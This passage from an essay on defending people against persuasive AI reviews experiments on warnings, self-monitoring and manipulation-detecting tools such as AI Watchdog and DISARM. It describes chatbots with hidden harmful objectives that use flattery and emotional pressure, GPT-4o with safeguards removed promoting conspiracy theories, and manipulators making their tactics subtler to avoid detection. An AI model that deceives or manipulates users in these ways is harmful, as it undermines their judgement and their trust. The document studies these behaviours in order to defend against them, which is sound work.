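The two warnings with the largest effects both mention an intention to persuade and give a reason to doubt that the AI will be fair. A notice that AI may be biased gives a reason for doubt but doesn't mention an intention to persuade, and it had no effect in a conversation. A similar warning, which Scientific American describes as telling people that the AI might expose them to misinformation, failed for writing assistants. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in topic, model and country, and the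 figures for the conspiracy theories and the literacy warning are both uncertain.

Making a warning more specific does not seem to be enough to make it more effective. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, telling people which side the AI would take reduced the change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning, a difference well within the range of chance. Naming a direction did matter in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, but the direction was always against the reader's own party, so people may have responded more to the idea of an opponent than to the extra detail.

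The difference between dialogue and autocomplete could also matter. Warned people argued more with ChatGPT, and people who had read the persuasive chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguments. Conversation makes this easy because each message states a position that the user can reply to. An autocomplete suggestion is half a sentence in the user's own email, so she would have to stop writing to argue with it. Even if the woman remembers that the assistant is biased towards the charge, she may not connect that with a phrase about safer streets.

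Researchers could separate these explanations by presenting the same arguments to some people through a chatbot and to others through writing suggestions, and giving half of each group Orchinik and Rand's warning. If the warning halved the effect in both formats, the warnings that failed probably had the wrong content. If it helped only in the chatbot conversation, the format would be the more likely reason they failed.

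### More discerning, or just harder to persuade?

A warning is most useful if it protects people from bad arguments while letting them learn from good ones. In the experiments described earlier, GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against them. A warning that halved both effects would prevent 6.8 points of the increase but also about 6 points of the decrease. Someone who mostly heard accurate arguments would be worse off with such a warning. A warning that made people more discerning would reduce the increase in belief more than the decrease.

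The best way to test whether a warning also makes people dismiss accurate arguments would be to warn a random half of participants, then give some people in each half accurate arguments and others misleading ones about the same question. None of the experiments on politics or conspiracy theories in this section did so. Orchinik and Rand say future work should examine whether warnings have this effect. They take the lack of a significant fall in trust as a sign that their warning was at least partly targeted, but a person can trust AI in general as much as before and still dismiss a sound argument in the conversation they were warned about.

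The results so far give more support to general resistance. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the AI was told to be truthful and argued for the consensus among economists, so the messages about its politics made its attempts to correct people less effective. Among people who saw no message, 34.4 per cent gave up their original belief entirely, compared with 22.1 per cent of those who read the stronger message. That message contained nothing to help them judge whether an argument about rent control was sound. Politicians who call a chatbot biased could also make its accurate answers less persuasive.

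The LLMimic tutorial also reduced compliance with both the charity's appeal and the request for money without a cause, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge as a possible limitation. As a hopeful sign, they point out that among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial offered more than the others to the charity ($71.81 against $62.45) and less to the AI that gave no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and only about a dozen people in the video group agreed to the second request, so a few generous offers could account for the difference.

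The conspiracy conversations suggest that disclosing an AI's aim need not reduce its influence much when it has good evidence. Belief still fell by 9.1 points among people who knew the AI was meant to change their minds. Even without a warning, the AI was far less persuasive when it offered no evidence. However, people can respond to evidence without checking whether it is true, and the experiments with GPT-4o showed that false evidence can be just as persuasive as true evidence.

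Discernment is easier to measure when decisions have a correct answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people made medical judgements with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In the first, everyone learned how often the AI made mistakes, stated as either its accuracy or its risk of error. Those who read the risk of error were less likely to follow its incorrect suggestions. This counts as better discernment only if they still followed the correct ones, because someone who ignored the AI altogether would also avoid its mistakes.

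## Could monitoring one's own mind ever be a defence against AI arguments?

Monitoring one's own mind can catch some crude manipulation, but it is too unreliable to be the main defence against AI arguments. People who notice an influence still have to judge how much of it to undo, and they can tell little about whether the arguments were sound from the feeling of being persuaded. Outside aids look more promising. In two experiments, software that flagged manipulative messages reduced an AI's influence, though neither experiment tested whether people would still listen to good arguments.

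### The case for listening freely

The woman discussing the congestion charge might say that she has no reason to avoid a persuasive chatbot, because she would notice if it tried to talk her into something and could then end the conversation or change her mind back. Meanwhile, she might learn something. Her position is reasonable, because she would miss out on many true beliefs if she refused to hear arguments. For it to work, she only has to notice the influences that would mislead her, early enough to do something about them.

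An old theory of belief supports the idea that people can defend themselves by monitoring their own minds. *Bias, Assent, and the Psychological Plausibility of Rational Irrationality*, an article on the blog Bet On It, quotes the psychologists Wilson and Brekke on an assumption that goes back to Descartes, that people first understand a claim and then freely decide whether to accept it. If that is right, hearing a falsehood is harmless, since people can reject it once they understand it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert defended a rival view, which he credited to Spinoza, that people accept a claim as they understand it and need further effort to reject it. Someone who is tired or distracted would then keep some claims that she would otherwise have rejected. Other psychologists dispute how often this happens. But on either theory, a chatbot that presents a dozen claims in a few minutes leaves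 people little time to reject any false ones.

In 1998 Wilson, Gilbert and Wheatley discussed people's everyday beliefs about protecting their minds, including their confidence that they can resist unwanted influence. Overconfidence is itself harmful, because people who trust their resistance have little reason to limit their exposure or take other precautions.

### What it takes to correct an influence

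Wilson and Brekke's 1994 article is about what they call mental contamination, in which mental processing that people are unaware of or cannot control gives them a judgement they do not want. To correct it, a person has to meet four conditions:

- she is aware of the influence
- she wants to correct it
- she knows its direction and size
- she is able to adjust her judgement.

Failing any one of these conditions is enough to leave her with the wrong view. If she met each one 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, she would meet all four only 24 per cent of the time. The conditions probably tend to occur together, which would raise that figure, but she would still meet all four less often than she meets the hardest one.

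People often don't notice an AI's bias or its influence on them. Most people who wrote with a biased assistant denied that it had influenced them, and participants who discussed policy with a one-sided Gemini leaned, on average, towards calling it balanced.

A user who realises that a chatbot changed her mind may be glad of the change and have no wish to undo it, because it looks like an improvement from her new position. She will want to undo it only if she suspects that something was wrong with how it happened.

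The direction of the influence is usually the easiest part to identify, since a chatbot that argues for a congestion charge is presumably pushing people towards supporting one. But in about one in ten of Wu and colleagues' trials, people misread which side an AI had taken. The direction is also hard to identify when an AI influences people by leaving something out, because they would have to know what was missing.

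Judging the size of the influence is much harder. In the worked example, the woman's view went from 40 to 55, and the control group suggests that she would have reached 44 without the chatbot. Suppose all 11 points of the chatbot's influence were unwanted. If she thinks it moved her by 3 points, she will correct her view to 52, which is still 8 points too high. If she has read that chatbots are extremely persuasive and thinks it moved her by 25, she will correct it to 30, which is 14 points too low and worse than leaving her view alone. Her correction helps only if her guess is between 0 and 22 points.

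Usually only part of an influence is unwanted. If 7 of the 11 points came from accurate traffic figures and 4 from a misleading story about an accident, she should aim for 51. She would be 7 points off if she removed the chatbot's whole influence and returned to 44, but only 4 points off if she did nothing.

People sometimes overcorrect for influences on their judgement. *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* describes an experiment in which 83 students judged a person whose behaviour was both good and bad. An earlier task, presented as unrelated, had brought a relevant character trait to mind. Students who were not reminded of the task judged the person in line with the trait, while those who were reminded leaned the other way. The article suggests that the reminded students may have been correcting for the task. If so, they knew about the influence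 and its direction but overestimated its size. In other experiments, according to Wilson and Brekke's survey of this research (quoted in Econlib, 2010), making people aware of an influence removed it in some cases and led them to correct too little in others.

The last condition is the ability to adjust. The woman can easily move a slider back to 44, but that does not make her believe what the slider shows. Changing the belief itself may be difficult, and research by the psychologists Cusimano and Goodwin suggests why. They found that people think others can change their beliefs at will more easily than they can change their own. When people consider their own beliefs, they tend to think of the evidence for them, which makes the beliefs feel outside their control. A person persuaded by a chatbot has the chatbot's evidence in mind, so her new view may feel like the only one the facts allow.

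People seem better able to correct for an AI's influence when they know which of its claims were false, because they can then stop relying on those claims. Knowing only that something influenced them doesn't tell them what to discount. This may be why rebutting an AI's false claims one by one undid its influence, while disclosing a writing assistant's bias did not.

### How much an inner alarm reveals

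Suppose the woman has an inner alarm, such as a sense that someone is rushing or flattering her. To use invented numbers, say she hears 100 arguments, of which 25 are misleading. The alarm goes off for 40 per cent of the misleading arguments and 20 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Misleading arguments | Sound arguments | Share that are misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 10 | 15 | 40% |
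| Alarm stays silent | 15 | 60 | 20% |
| All arguments | 25 | 75 | 25% |

When her alarm goes off, the probability that an argument is misleading rises from 25 to 40 per cent, so the argument is still more likely to be sound than misleading. When it doesn't go off, the probability falls only to 20 per cent. Most misleading arguments don't set it off.

The alarm's value depends on how many times more often it sounds for misleading arguments than for others. Before it sounds, the odds that an argument is misleading are 1 to 3. The alarm is twice as common for misleading arguments, so it doubles those odds to 2 to 3, which is the 40 per cent chance in the table. If it sounded for 40 per cent of both kinds of argument, the odds would stay at 1 to 3 and she would learn nothing from it, however strongly she felt it.

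That is a problem for anyone who treats the feeling of changing her mind as a warning sign. Sound arguments change minds too, and GPT-4o moved people about as far when it promoted conspiracy theories as when it debunked them. A warning based only on belief change would have occurred about equally often in both kinds of conversation. Even if the woman detected her 15-point change perfectly, she would not know whether to undo it.

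Real suspicions may be rarer and more accurate than the hypothetical alarm. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, about 15 per cent of people with a manipulative agent volunteered a suspicion, compared with about 1 per cent of those with the neutral agent. If a quarter of agents were manipulative, a volunteered suspicion would raise the probability of manipulation from 25 to about 80 per cent, but the absence of one would lower it only to 22 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is shaky because only one person suspected the neutral agent. The 22 per cent figure is more reliable.

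The absence of an alarm is less reassuring when more of the arguments are misleading, which is also when people most need a defence. If 75 of the 100 arguments were misleading, as they might be with a chatbot built to deceive, 69 per cent of those that didn't trigger the woman's alarm would be misleading.

### What self-monitoring can do

Some tactics do produce a noticeable feeling. People who read goodbyes from companion apps disliked the chatbots that begged or grabbed. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who had chatted with an early version of an AI agent designed to steer them towards harmful choices. The agent was often so obvious that they recognised its intent on their own. One described having "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", until labels on its messages named the tactics. The researchers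 then made the agent subtler for their main experiment. Anyone building a manipulative chatbot could do the same, so people's ability to notice crude tactics may mostly lead manipulators to avoid them.

Research on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, offers a broader argument for self-monitoring. In *Why metacognition matters in politically contested domains*, Fischer and Fleming (2024) review evidence that people who can tell when they might be wrong are more open to correction. People who are highly confident in a belief give extra weight to evidence that supports it and neglect evidence against it. Knowing that a belief could be mistaken may therefore help someone judge a chatbot's arguments better, whichever side those arguments favour.

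Researchers measure metacognitive insight by whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Similarly, a feeling that an argument is misleading is useful only if it arises more often for misleading arguments than for sound ones. This insight seems to be weakest on the topics where people most worry about persuasion. In one study that Fischer and Fleming describe, people had a good idea of what they knew about general science, but their confidence in their answers about climate change was a poor guide to whether those answers were correct. The effects of metacognitive insight on political beliefs also tend to be small.

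Training might make self-monitoring a better defence. A person could read arguments with and without misleading claims, say which ones seemed suspicious, and learn after each answer whether she was right. Suppose a quarter of the arguments were misleading, and training raised the share of these she flagged from 40 to 60 per cent while she still flagged 20 per cent of the sound ones. An argument she flagged would then have a 50 per cent chance of being misleading, and one she didn't flag would have a 14 per cent chance. People get little of this feedback in ordinary life, because they seldom find out which of the arguments they accepted were misleading. But this kind of training is only a proposal, and Fischer and Fleming report that researchers still disagree about whether metacognitive insight can be improved.

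Reflection may also help people change their minds. O'Leary and Fletcher (2024), in *Thinking about Believing*, asked 155 American college students how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 6, that scientists should be able to modify human DNA. Each student then read a short passage arguing against their position. Half answered questions about how the passage compared with their beliefs and how convincing it was, while the other half answered questions about its grammar and composition. All the students then rated the statement again.

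| | Compared the passage with their beliefs | Considered its grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement towards the passage | 0.82 points | 0.47 points |
| Moved towards the passage | 43% | 35% |
| Did not move | 52% | 62% |
| Moved away from it | 5% | 4% |

Both groups changed their views on average. The difference between them, 0.35 points, was not quite statistically significant (p = .055) and is compatible with anything from no effect to about 0.7 points. That is too uncertain to show that reflecting on one's beliefs makes people update more, though O'Leary and Fletcher call it an important trend. We also can't tell from the experiment whether reflection helped compared with simply reading, because everyone answered some kind of question about the passage. Students who rated their own metacognitive skills highly changed their views about as much as the others.

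If anything, the students who examined their own beliefs moved further towards the view in the passage, so even a clear result would not have supported self-monitoring as a defence. Moving towards a sound argument is good, but these passages were brief and one-sided, and readers of the one against gene editing were invited to imagine the Nazis having the technology. The experiment did not compare good arguments with bad ones, so it cannot show whether reflection helps people tell them apart.

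Someone who favours listening freely could reply that people can update their beliefs sensibly without noticing. Suppose the chatbot gives the woman an accurate figure for how much traffic fell in another city, and her support rises by as much as the figure warrants. She has responded well to evidence even if she can't say afterwards how much her view changed, just as a driver can slow down sensibly for rain without remembering it. On this view, the gap between felt and measured change is a flaw in self-knowledge that may not harm people's beliefs about the world.

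This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that unnoticed change must be irrational. But it also weakens the original defence, which depended on her noticing when she was being misled. If sound arguments can change her mind without her noticing, misleading ones presumably can too.

### Declining to act on arguments

A different policy does not depend on a feeling that something is wrong. In his essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes reading books of fringe ancient history and finding them entirely convincing. He then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that, in a field he did not know, finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was true. His policy is therefore not to act on an argument merely because he cannot refute it.

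His reasoning is the same as in the case of equal alarm rates. If false arguments in some field are as likely to convince a person as true ones, being convinced shouldn't change how likely she thinks the conclusion is. Failing to find a flaw is also weak evidence that the argument is sound, especially against an AI, which can produce arguments faster than she can check them.

The policy blocks good arguments along with bad ones, so whether it is worth following depends on how much harm the bad ones do. For the same 100 invented arguments, suppose that acting on a sound argument does one unit of good and acting on a misleading one does c units of harm. Acting on every argument then yields a net good of 75 − 25c, acting only when the alarm is silent yields 60 − 15c, and acting on none yields 0.

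| Policy | Sound arguments acted on | Misleading arguments acted on | Best policy if c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every argument | 75 | 25 | below 1.5 |
| Ignore arguments that set off the alarm | 60 | 15 | between 1.5 and 4 |
| Act on no argument | 0 | 0 | above 4 |

So even a poor alarm has some use when being misled would do moderate harm. Relying on it means rejecting too many good arguments when the stakes are low and accepting too many bad ones when they are high. Alexander's policy therefore suits decisions that could do serious harm and are hard to reverse, such as moving one's savings or stopping a medicine on a chatbot's advice, but not minor ones such as choosing a restaurant.

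The policy governs only what people do, so the woman could refuse to sign a petition for the congestion charge and still come to support it. An autocomplete suggestion may influence her without presenting an argument she could decline to act on. The policy also favours her earlier views, which helps only if they came from a better source than the chatbot.

### Written records and later ratings

Before the conversation, the woman could write down her rating, her reasons and how sure she is. Afterwards she could rate the charge again and note which claims changed her mind. This proposed defence is untested, and the evidence for it is indirect.

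A written record would solve the problem of memory almost completely. Someone who had written down that she started at 40 could not later tell herself that she had started at 52. If a claim that moved her proved false, her notes on it would also help, because people often keep an opinion after forgetting the reasons for it. But she could not learn from the record what had caused the change or whether it was justified.

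Writing down their views beforehand could commit people to them. Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking people for their opinions before the writing task for this reason. People who cling to the view they recorded might resist sound arguments as well as misleading ones.

She would also have to remember how noisy single ratings are. Averaging four ratings before the conversation and four after it would halve the error in her measured change, from 11.3 points to about 5.7, provided she spread them out and did not just repeat the number she remembered. She could also rate a few issues that she does not discuss with the chatbot, as a rough substitute for a control group. If her view of bus lanes drifted by 12 points over the same period, a 15-point change on the congestion charge would look less remarkable.

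She could also wait a few weeks before deciding, then rate the charge again. More than half of an AI's persuasive effect can fade within a month, so waiting would weaken the influence without any introspection. But the effect of good arguments presumably fades too, and waiting makes her more discerning only if she uses the time to check the chatbot's claims or hear the other side. Researchers could test whether keeping records or waiting reduces the effect of misleading arguments more than that of accurate ones.

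### Software that watches the conversation

If people cannot reliably notice manipulation themselves, software might notice it for them. *AI Watchdog* describes an animated dog that sits beside the chat window and barks when a separate AI model detects manipulation. The model checks for flattery, favouritism towards a brand, claims to have human feelings or memories, topics introduced without the user asking, and harmful advice. In a test, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation about social media with a chatbot that used each of these tactics once per task. They could flag any message that seemed manipulative.

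The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. One group had no help. A second read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and a third read the briefing and also practised writing a manipulative message. The other two groups saw a warning whenever the software detected a tactic. One could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

| Group | Followed the AI's steer | Flagged manipulative messages |
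|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning clearly reduced how often people did what the AI wanted. The researchers had expected the warning with a compulsory reply to work best, because it makes people stop and think. But the two warnings did not differ clearly from each other or from the briefings, so the experiment does not show that thinking harder is useless or that warnings work better than briefings.

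The clearest benefit was in the choice of hotel. The chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative, and 50 per cent of people without help chose it, compared with 13 per cent of those with the dismissible warning. Most of the other choices are harder to judge. For example, accepting a suggestion that came with a compliment counted as following the steer, even though the suggestion may have been good.

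People were very poor at spotting the tactics themselves. Four in five never flagged a manipulative message. In the group without help, 10 of the 28 messages (36 per cent) were meant to be manipulative, and the share was almost the same, about 35 per cent, among the messages people didn't flag. The software did much better. In the group with dismissible warnings, it missed an average of 1.27 of the 10 manipulative messages per person and raised 4.07 false alarms among the other 18, measured against the chatbot's script. Of the messages that triggered a warning, 68 per cent were manipulative, compared with 8 per cent of those that did not. These figures are approximate, because the chatbot did not always follow its script.

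The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who were busy planning a trip and may have noticed flattery without bothering to flag it. The same reluctance to flag may also explain why the dismissible warning changed people's choices but barely changed how often they flagged messages, since there is little point in flagging a message that the warning has already marked. After the tasks, people given this warning rated manipulation as no more present than people without help did (3.12 against 3.51 out of 7), but with only 30 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one point.

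DISARM, the system that Smith and colleagues built after their interviews, gives people more information. After the AI's third reply, it displays a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it labels manipulative replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who click on a label see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden motive it may serve. A summary shows how often the chatbot has used such tactics.

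In the main experiment, 488 Americans chose a topic and asked for advice from an agent with a hidden harmful objective, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. Participants without DISARM moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the agent was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those with it, a reduction of 78 per cent. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95 per cent confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

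DISARM may have prevented more of the real persuasion than that percentage suggests. The system offered people topics on which they had given low ratings, and such ratings tend to rise the second time by chance alone, so some of the 3.3 points may be noise. This should not bias the 12-point difference between the groups, because people were assigned to them at random. But random assignment does not rule out that people who had read a notice about manipulation felt they should report resisting it.

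Noticing, trust and influence moved together in one experiment but not in the other:

| | *AI Watchdog*, dismissible warning | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | No detectable rise in flagging or awareness | Advice rated more biased (5.55 against 4.30 out of 7) |
| Trust | No detectable difference in trust in AI | Less trust in the agent's intentions (3.51 against 5.02 out of 7) |
| Influence | Fewer choices in line with the AI's steer (53.7% against 71.7%) | Less movement in belief (3.3 against 15.3 points) |

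The difference may be partly due to measurement, because DISARM's participants rated the agent they had talked with, while participants in the other experiment rated their trust in AI in general. With DISARM, people's intention to act on the agent's advice fell less than their opinion of its ethics, so some who distrusted the agent still planned to follow its advice. Their confidence in their final belief rose by about 11 points on a 100-point scale, almost exactly as much as without DISARM, so feeling surer did not show that they had escaped the agent's influence.

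Awareness did not always lead people to argue, either. Smith and colleagues classified the 1,927 messages from people who had DISARM and found that about 40 per cent showed no resistance. People disputed the content of the advice in 28 per cent of their messages and challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5 per cent. Those who went along with the agent more often tended to move further towards its objective (r = 0.28), though people who found it convincing would have objected less anyway.

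The DISARM researchers asked everyone whether their opinion had changed and why, but did not include the answers in their analysis. Comparing those answers with the ratings would show whether the labels made people better at judging how much their opinions had changed or only reduced the change.

Neither system is ready to protect people from an arbitrary chatbot. DISARM's labels came from the agent's own record, made before each reply, of which tactic it planned to use, so the system did not have to detect tactics, and a real manipulator would not share its plans. When an AI classifier and two human readers labelled the tactics from the text alone, the classifier matched the readers barely better than chance would predict, and the readers agreed only moderately with each other. The classifier in *AI Watchdog* had an easier job because the chatbot's instructions called for blatant examples,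 such as claiming to remember the smell of bread.

The experiments also leave out honest agents, the most important case for testing whether people can tell good advice from manipulation. All of DISARM's participants talked with a manipulative agent, so rejecting whatever it said was a good strategy. Putting the same labels on an honest agent's replies would show whether they make people distrust advice in general. False alarms could also turn people against good advice, and *AI Watchdog* produced about four of them for every nine correct alarms.

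*AI Watchdog* points out that software of this kind is a second layer of persuasion, which a dishonest company could use to steer people. It therefore calls for independent audits of the monitor and for software that runs on the user's own device, so that nobody else collects their conversations. Neither experiment tested whether a warning would lead people to close the window, as a user at home could, because participants had to finish their tasks or send at least seven messages.
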